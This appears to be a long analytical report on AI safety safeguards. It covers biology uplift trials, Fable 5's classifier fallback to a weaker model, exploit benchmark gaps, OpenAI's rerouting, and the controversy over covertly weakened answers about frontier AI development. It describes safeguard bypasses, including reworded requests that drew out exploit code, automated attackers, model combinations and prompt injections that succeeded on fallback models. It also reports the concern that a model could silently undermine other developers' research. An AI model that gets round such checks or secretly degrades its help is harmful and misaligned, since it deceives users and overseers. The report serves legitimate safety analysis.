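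Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

The result is consistent with that conclusion, but there were too few teams to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The time saved is an estimate because no team worked without the model, and nobody tested the plans.

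In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with five biologists and a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting technical problems, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

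The generalists in these exercises had doctorates in biology and worked beside someone skilled in using AI. The exercises therefore show that a strong model can narrow the gap between two kinds of trained scientist, but not that it can do the same for a novice such as an undergraduate.

Other results in the June card suggest that users need expertise to get the most from the model. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model's performance matched the user's scientific knowledge, although less expert users still did significantly better than a group with only the internet. Biology reviewers found the model's experimental plans superficial until an expert refined them. In a separate trial, five teams of three, each including a biologist with a PhD, used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least in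 acquisition and production, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic's September results help explain why expertise matters. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Mythos 5.1 also tended to dismiss practical obstacles until someone questioned it about them.

Several expert reviewers had a different impression of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's April 2026 system card, they independently reported that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people may not recognise mistakes outside their own field. Both impressions can be right, because someone with little knowledge may learn the most from a model and still end up with a plan that doesn't work, while an expert who learns less can turn the output into something usable.

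### Comparing weaker and stronger models

Anthropic has also tested how much models of different strength help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists the 2025 results as uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The weaker model's gain over the comparison group was a little under half the stronger one's. The ratios compare scores for written plans, and a plan that scores twice as well isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

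A trial in the April 2026 card shows this problem more clearly. Biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
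| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with the strongest model wrote the best plans on average, significantly better than those of biologists with only the internet. But the best plan written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. A single critical failure ruins the procedure, so no plan in any group would have worked as written. A capable person would have had less to repair in the plans written with the stronger model, but a trial that counted only working plans would have found no difference between the groups.

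The differences between groups are also uncertain. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with its predecessor, but the predecessor's group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview version as having its safeguards removed but doesn't describe the Opus versions that way, so refusals may account for part of the gap between the Mythos Preview and Opus groups.

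In a smaller trial, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and the company's own Beam. Twenty people without a science or technology education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other sources. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi K3 group scored zero. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

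Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary tools. The person who scored 56 also matters, because one capable person could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a median of zero doesn't show how well the best performer in a larger group would do. Beam's lower average might reflect refusals as well as weaker ability. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%.

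### The same answer for a novice and an expert

The trials suggest that a partial answer's danger depends on how many of its gaps the user can fill. Suppose an answer leaves k critical gaps and the user has a chance q of finding and fixing each one. As in the chain of steps, the chances multiply if the gaps are independent:

chance of a working plan = qᵏ

In the invented example below, a novice has a 0.1 chance of fixing each gap and an expert has a 0.8 chance. If the AI refuses to help, both can still use the internet, which leaves them with ten gaps to fix.

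| Response | Gaps left | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| Weakened answer | 4 | 0.01% | 41% |
| Refusal | 10 | almost never | 11% |

Weakening the answer removes nearly all the risk from the novice, and refusing would add little protection. For the expert, weakening the answer only halves the chance of success, which stays almost four times as high as after a refusal. A developer worried mainly about novices could reasonably weaken its model's answers, but one worried about trained scientists has a much stronger reason to have the model refuse or to check who is asking.

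Novices greatly outnumber experts, so a measure that stops only novices may still prevent many attempts. But experts are more likely to succeed to begin with, so even a modest improvement in their chances could add more risk than a large relative improvement for people who nearly always fail.

The same pattern applies to honest users, so weakening an AI system can hurt novices more than experts. A vaccine researcher can repair a partial answer with some extra time. A student may follow the same answer until the experiment fails, without knowing what went wrong.

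The example treats each person's skill as fixed, but people can also learn from a model. The crop exercises suggest that generalists can come close to specialists when a strong model supplies the background knowledge. If a weakened model omits a few details but still explains the field well, it may leave a larger k but also increase q. This would matter most for people with some scientific training, who may be almost able to fill the remaining gaps.

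### The 2025 forecasts

Researchers can't run experiments on a real epidemic, so they have also asked people to estimate how much safeguards would reduce the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

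The median expert put this risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, the estimates fell back close to the original level when experts assumed mitigations including safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

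Screening can stop an attacker at a physical step no matter how much an AI model has helped, so the combined estimate doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the safeguards on models. It also doesn't show whether a weakened answer would work as well as a refusal.

The 2025 forecasts also predate the published results of the Active Site trial, so they are best read as a record of informed opinion at the time. In a companion survey to the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The institute's later report, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, found that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

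### What no trial has tested

No trial has given the same participants both a full model and a deliberately weakened version of it, let alone a version that refuses. Anthropic's comparisons used separate groups and different models. Nobody has tested whether GPT-5's less detailed answers, or the removal of dangerous biology from a model's training data, would hinder a person doing lab work. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how safeguards change the test results of biology assistants, but explicitly leaves human capability to other research.

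Experienced biologists are also missing from the laboratory evidence. The Active Site trial involved only novices, and the trials with PhD biologists ended with written plans. These trials therefore did not test whether the people most likely to turn a partial answer into a working result can do so.

A trial comparing full answers, weakened answers and refusals would have to be large. If the success rate were as low as in Active Site's internet group, researchers would need roughly 300 people per group, or about 900 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would need more if weakening had a smaller effect. They could use fewer by measuring progress through each stage, or by having each participant alternate between versions of the model on different tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with AI and the internet. Alternating would work best for computer-based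 tasks, because people who have completed a laboratory task once will find it easier the next time.

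## Passing risky requests to a weaker model: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Cybersecurity allows a more direct test of weakening than biology does, because Anthropic has run the same automated tests on a strong model and its weaker substitute. Anthropic released the strong model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. OpenAI had set up a similar fallback four months earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents. Both companies expected that the weaker model could do little harm and would still be useful to people flagged by mistake.

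### From flag to fallback

Anthropic checks for hacking requests in two stages. First, a probe runs on all traffic and looks for patterns that suggest an attack in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks the conversation, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to stop Fable 5 from answering. This saves Anthropic from running a second language model on every harmless request.

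Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of prohibited exchanges, altered versions of them that imitate attempts to get past safeguards, and attacks generated by an automated testing system. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because those would let someone abuse the model on a large scale.

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then reruns the request in the same conversation, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Developers who use the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, get a refusal with a reason unless they have opted in to a fallback.

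Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. An honest administrator could therefore trigger one by uploading a log that contains traces of an attack. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and it may return to Opus if the flagged text is still there. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation instead.

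Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists biology and chemistry as another area the classifiers cover, along with distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, kept the same system but used Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking.

### What Opus 4.8 can still do

Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted partners, runs without the cyber safeguards, so comparing it with Opus 4.8 shows how much ability the fallback removes. The June 2026 system card reports four tests of how well models find software flaws and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner does not want.

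| Test | Mythos 5 (unrestricted) | Opus 4.8 (fallback) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| ExploitBench: average checkpoints reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | 48% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model could alter the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 44% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

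The reductions differ because the tests stop at different points between a flaw and a working attack. In CyberGym, the model is given a description of a known flaw and only has to reproduce it. Both models usually can, so their scores can't differ much. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier model found and has to write an exploit that copies a secret file. Opus 4.8 often gains partial control of the program but rarely turns that into a working exploit. The 88.4% and 8.8% figures include only finished exploits, so most of the 90% reduction comes from that one hard step.

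For each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, ExploitBench sets 16 checkpoints, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code. Opus 4.8 reaches many of the early checkpoints, which raises its average.

OSS-Fuzz shows the same pattern within a single test. The models searched for flaws in 228 open-source projects without hints about where to look. Mythos 5 made the software crash on 80.0% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 61.5%, a reduction of 23%. Opus 4.8 altered the program's memory on 44% fewer targets than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took full control of the program on 13 targets and Opus 4.8 on none.

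This pattern favours defenders because the fallback hinders finding flaws least and building exploits most. An administrator who wants to fix a server mainly needs to find its flaws, while most attackers need a working exploit. However, an attacker who can turn a crash into an exploit without help loses little, much as a trained biologist can fill the gaps in a partial answer.

The scores don't directly measure how well a model could carry out a real attack. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an exploit that works in the test would not be enough to take over someone's computer. Mythos 5 and every model in ExploitBench also ran with their safeguards off, whereas a flagged user gets a version of Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards.

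### Retries and unfinished work

An 8.8% success rate seems low, but an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and 24 attempts would match what Mythos 5 achieves in one. Retrying is also cheap, because attackers can test exploits on their own copies of the browser. Only the company that runs the model is in a position to notice.

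The attempts are probably not independent. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 groups of crashes, and some crashes are likely to be much easier to exploit than others. Suppose Opus 4.8 always succeeded with five of the groups and never with the other 45, for an average of 10%. An attacker who made ten attempts on one randomly chosen group would still succeed only 10% of the time, while one who tried ten different groups would succeed about 69% of the time. The fallback would therefore protect much better against an attacker with a single flaw to work on than against one with many, and Opus 4.8 is fairly good at finding more flaws.

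It is also unclear how much Opus 4.8 gains from work Fable 5 has already begun. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 out of a possible 300 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). Because Opus 4.8 takes over in the same conversation, it may be able to use whatever Fable 5 has worked out by then.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so the system card gives no separate cyber scores for it. The launch announcement reports tests in which Fable 5 stopped when flagged instead of falling back, and it made no progress on the tasks. Fable 5's turns before a flag may therefore contribute little, but testing the two models in sequence would give better evidence.

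For some harmful tasks, the fallback's lower ability makes no difference. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get short hacking tasks done that models older than Opus 4.8 could usually complete. The attacker succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. A weaker model can therefore be an easier target, because it has the necessary ability and less protection. Many of the tasks were simple or dual-use, so the figures do not measure serious attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards during brief testing.

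### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company said the letter contained no specific details of the government's security concern, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

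Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same work on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another competitor's model, Kimi K2.7, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

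If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no more help than models that were already available. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can check it by testing the models Anthropic named.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 had also reproduced the demonstration, so the fallback did not make the system less capable of this task. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocking the technique could still be worthwhile if someone might adapt it to a harder task. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

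The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how severe a bypass is. One of the scale's four proposed criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The technique that led to the suspension would score very low on that criterion.

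### What honest users lose

Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's. At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That percentage is low, but most of the flagged sessions may well have been harmless. For example, if one session in a thousand is an attack and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including every attack, then 49 out of every 50 flagged sessions are false positives.

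An average over all sessions also hides large differences between users. Someone drafting a marketing plan might never see a fallback, whereas Fable 5 initially sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback sometimes comically broad. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also found the filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but considered them consistent with Anthropic's stated aims and noted that users are told when a filter triggers.

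In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology and retrained the classifier on them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now interpret a patient's laboratory results or help a student with coursework. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement does not give the rate at which it misses dangerous requests. The 85% therefore measures the gain in useful work, and the effect on risk is less certain.

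Professional biologists benefited much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that sorts requests by subject would have trouble telling that project from an attempt to make a poison.

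Some of the lost work has nothing to do with hacking or biological weapons. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on the release of Fable 5.1, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 technical tasks on subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. They are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened.

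The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap is only about 1.8 times its own standard error. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5's 52.3%, so on this test, a strong model that sometimes fell back to a weaker one did better than a weaker model used throughout.

Anthropic's alternative to broad safeguards was to delay Fable 5 until it had a more precise biology classifier, which it estimates would have taken weeks or months. Programmers and office workers would have gone without the stronger model during that time, even though the dangerous requests were in fields that few of them ever ask about.

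### Rerouting at OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out. When classifiers detected signs of suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, which it had not rated High.

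The published scores do not show how much ability the rerouting removed. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from the previous generation, on professional hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough across whole operations. These scores are only a rough guide because the fallback was GPT-5.2, not GPT-5.2-Codex. If those two models had similar abilities, the rerouting may have made long operations less reliable but changed little for an attacker who needed a single exploit.

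Developers soon complained. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a paying user reported that the system had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on the logs and found GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had warned that its safeguards might affect people doing security work, but developers could not tell from this general warning which model had written a particular answer. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of false triggers and quoted the company's plan to add notices wherever people use Codex.

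Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that, by late April, a notice and the model name in the logs showed the rerouting. Vaughan also found dozens of reports of false positives on the Codex project's public page. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything from an account until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. Unlike a separate decision on each request, account-wide rerouting makes retries harder. But a security engineer whom the classifier wrongly flags several times can also get the weaker model for unrelated work.

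With GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI left the choice of a weaker model to the user. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. When a request to Sol or Terra looks risky, an extra automated check runs before the answer can continue. OpenAI tells users that this can take time, and may offer to retry the request on Luna, which does not use the extra check. OpenAI promises on its help page that this control will never switch models silently.

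| Flagged model | Model that may answer instead | What triggers the switch | OpenAI's cyber rating for the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | The classifiers | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | The user's choice | High |

This fallback is unusual because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Luna as High for cybersecurity. It gives the other two models the same rating, and treats all three as High for biology as well. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, which causes friction for honest users. OpenAI introduced the retry for this reason, but it also offers the retry to people who mean harm.

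This may still be reasonable. The High rating covers a wide range of ability, and a model near the bottom of the range could be much less useful to an attacker than Sol. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model, and its usage policies and other protections still apply to Luna. But the rating alone gives no reason to think that sending risky requests to Luna is safe. Showing that would require a comparison of Sol and Luna like the one Anthropic published for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, including the hardest steps of an attack.

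### When the fallback model is easier to attack

A weaker model may be worse at recognising manipulation, as well as at writing exploits. This matters most in prompt injection, where the classifier may correctly flag dangerous content in a web page or file and then pass the task to a model that is easier to fool.

According to paddo's summary, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its normal fallbacks switched on. In one set of coding tests, the system sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and attacks succeeded only when that model answered. None succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. In tests where the agent operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8.

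These figures do not prove that Opus 4.8 caused the failures, because the classifiers probably send it the most dangerous-looking attacks and may have left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Running the same flagged attacks on Fable 5.1 without a fallback would test whether Opus 4.8 was responsible. On a different prompt injection test, the system fell back to Opus 4.8 in 23% of cases with no apparent harm, and Fable 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had tested.

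However, in a passage that paddo quotes from the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 alone did slightly better on alignment than Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks on. Anthropic attributes this to fallback models sometimes answering misuse requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

How often this happens depends on the pair of models. In the June 2026 card, Opus 4.8, the weaker model, responded harmlessly to 97.5% of ordinary harmful requests, slightly more than the 97.1% for Mythos 5. A developer would need to test each new pair on the requests that its classifiers flag.

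### Why a safe fallback may not stay safe

Developers tend to use a recent strong model as the fallback because it gives honest users the best answers. But as models improve, the next fallback may be capable enough to need its own safeguards. This had already happened at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026. Opus 5, which answered Fable 5.1's flagged biology questions, had its own fallback for hacking, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

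| Model the user chose | Fallback for offensive hacking | Fallback for dual-use biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | None |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions with safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not make the same judgement about Opus 5.5. A fallback that is acceptable in one field can therefore be too strong in another. A developer that moved every fallback to its second-best model would eventually restore the abilities it meant to withhold.

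Keeping an old model as the fallback avoids that problem but makes false positives worse for users, because each new release widens the gap between the model they chose and the one that answers. Anthropic has partly offset this by flagging fewer requests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user, and that its cyber classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

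An old model can become more dangerous without being changed, as people learn how to use it and build better software around it. In ExploitBench, telling Mythos 5 to keep trying when it stopped early raised its average from 10.44 checkpoints to 10.75, a small gain from a prompt that took almost no effort to add. Combining models can also increase the danger, which testing each model separately would miss. In a test described by paddo, the security firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a working exploit from that model alone, but obtained four with the help of a second, weaker model.

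As competitors' models improve, a fixed fallback model gives attackers less extra help. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 checkpoints, not far behind Opus 4.8's 5.56. Once many other models match Opus 4.8, blocking it from answering will protect fewer people, even if attackers have learned to get more out of it. A developer has to keep measuring both the fallback's ability and the alternatives, because the results soon go out of date.

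### Fallback compared with refusal

Refusing a risky request would do little more to stop someone who wants to misuse Fable 5 than passing it to Opus 4.8, which was already available to the same users as a separate model. After a delay of a few seconds, that person could paste the same request into Opus 4.8, as the help page suggests to users who have turned automatic switching off. To gain more protection, Anthropic would have to restrict Opus 4.8 as well, and the attacker could then turn to GPT-5.5 or another competitor.

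A fallback saves an honest user a few seconds and also keeps a long task moving, since Opus 4.8 can often do the part that a defender needs. A refusal triggered by a false positive might stop an agent working overnight and leave the job unfinished until morning. Anthropic describes an answer from Opus 4.8 as a far better experience than an outright refusal, and the CyberGym scores support that for ordinary security work.

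The case for refusal is stronger when an attacker can use the work the first model has already done, because a fallback passes the conversation to a model that may be able to finish the task. Refusal is also safer when hostile text has triggered the flag, because pausing lets the user inspect the page or file before any model acts on it. A developer could choose the response based on the type of flag, for example by sending a question about a known software flaw to the weaker model but pausing an agent that has just read a suspicious email.

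Anthropic already varies its response to distillation attempts. When someone appears to be extracting Fable 5's abilities to train a competing model, Opus 4.8 can answer instead, because the valuable material is what only Fable 5 can produce. When someone tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks the request. A fallback would still give away some of what the classifier is meant to protect, because a weaker Claude model's reasoning could also help a competitor.

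## Weakening answers without telling the user: Fable 5 and AI development

When Fable 5 passes a hacking or biology question to Opus 4.8, the user sees a notice. But at its release on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 would give a less effective answer, without notifying the user, if someone asked for help building frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and dropped the secrecy within about two days, after AI researchers protested.

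### What Anthropic disclosed

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. It covered work such as pretraining pipelines (the software behind a new model's first and largest stage of training), the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic listed three methods as examples:

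- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activations as it works, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on that changes the model's answers while the main model stays as it was.

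The passage gave no indication of how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share would be much larger within those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would be affected. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, which would make the share smaller.

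Anthropic said it was worried that Fable 5 could speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it. Anthropic later also gave a national security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

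### The case for secrecy

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement explaining why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, because every notice shows them which requests the classifier catches, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and flag very few harmless requests.

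The published rates fit this argument. Fable 5's visible classifiers triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch, compared with 0.03% of traffic for the hidden safeguard. But the difference doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, because a session can contain many requests and far more people ask about biology and security than about training frontier models.

The argument also assumes that the people Anthropic wanted to hinder would not notice. AI developers are unusually well placed to notice, because they can run and time the code a model gives them. A developer could compare Fable 5's success rate on training code with its rate on similar work that the safeguard doesn't cover. The developer would need about 290 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, but only a little over 20 of each for a drop from 80% to 40%. A hidden safeguard is therefore hard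 to detect only if it leaves most of the model's help in place.

A large rival laboratory has the resources to run such a comparison, and the system card gave it a reason to. A graduate student whose request the safeguard caught by mistake would probably never run 290 tasks. Secrecy would still have slowed the rival somewhat, because a general suspicion doesn't show which answers are weak. But secrecy would have worked best against people like the student, whom Anthropic had the least reason to hinder.

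### How a hidden weak answer does harm

mkotlikov's main complaint in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* is that Fable 5 would neither refuse nor send the user to a weaker model. Users who receive a weak answer that looks normal have no reason to ask a colleague, try another company's model or do the work themselves, as they could after a refusal.

A user who isn't told that an answer was weakened can lose more than one who is refused an answer. In the invented example below, a correct answer saves a researcher 10 hours, and acting on a wrong one wastes 20. Checking an answer takes 3 hours and catches every error. The full model is right 90% of the time and the weakened one 60%.

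| Response | Average hours saved if the researcher doesn't check | If the researcher checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 7 | 6 |
| Weakened answer | −2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who believes the model is at full strength is right not to check its answers, but loses two hours on average if the model has secretly been weakened. If told about the weakening, the same researcher would check and save three hours. A weakened answer is therefore better than a refusal only for people who know it is weak.

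The safeguard is meant to waste the hours of a rival who is breaking the terms of service, and Zhang and colleagues made the same point about wrong answers in biology. A user flagged by mistake loses hours in the same way, and the harm can spread to other people. A researcher who drops a promising training method because the model's code ran badly may publish the failure, and others may then drop the method too.

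Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a complaint from Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, that people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would find the model getting worse at the AI part of their work. The examples in the system card are much narrower, so he may have overestimated the safeguard's reach. But because users weren't notified when it was applied, no one outside Anthropic could count the false positives.

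### Effectiveness and honesty

Whether hidden weakening works is a separate question from whether it is honest. A safeguard that deceives every rival laboratory could also mislead paying customers, and fully disclosing a safeguard would not guarantee that it slows anyone down.

Anthropic's best defence against the charge of dishonesty is that it published the policy. Anyone who read the system card knew that Fable 5 might hold back on this subject, and only the individual cases were secret. Developers also routinely shape their models' answers in training without disclosing each effect. But few customers read the card's 319 pages, and those who did still could not tell whether a given answer had been weakened. A standing notice in the product that answers about frontier AI development may be weaker would have been more honest without revealing exactly what triggers the classifier, though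 it would also have made users in the field doubt every answer.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the honesty objection most forcefully in Interconnects. He accepted the visible filters but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He worried that a later model might silently manipulate a workplace if it judged a use of AI to be unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had done nothing of the kind. His comparison to misalignment is still useful because Anthropic's own risk assessment for Fable 5 includes the possibility that a misaligned model undermines research at other AI developers. If Fable 5 had started writing poor training code at such a company, the engineers could not have told whether the model was misaligned or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

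### Trust, outside tests and competition

Lambert also wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. If one answer in ten is poor for ordinary reasons, and every secretly weakened answer is also poor, the safeguard accounts for only about one in 330 poor answers across all traffic. The proportion would be far higher for someone who works on training infrastructure every day, but that person can't find out what it is. The safeguard therefore reduces trust among many people whose requests never trigger it. Goldman adds that developers had already complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which they said had made it worse.

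Hidden weakening also makes outside tests harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of technical tasks carried out by typed commands, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. It also reports that Fable 5 visibly fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, which probably explains much of the gap. If the weakening had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have underestimated the model's capability.

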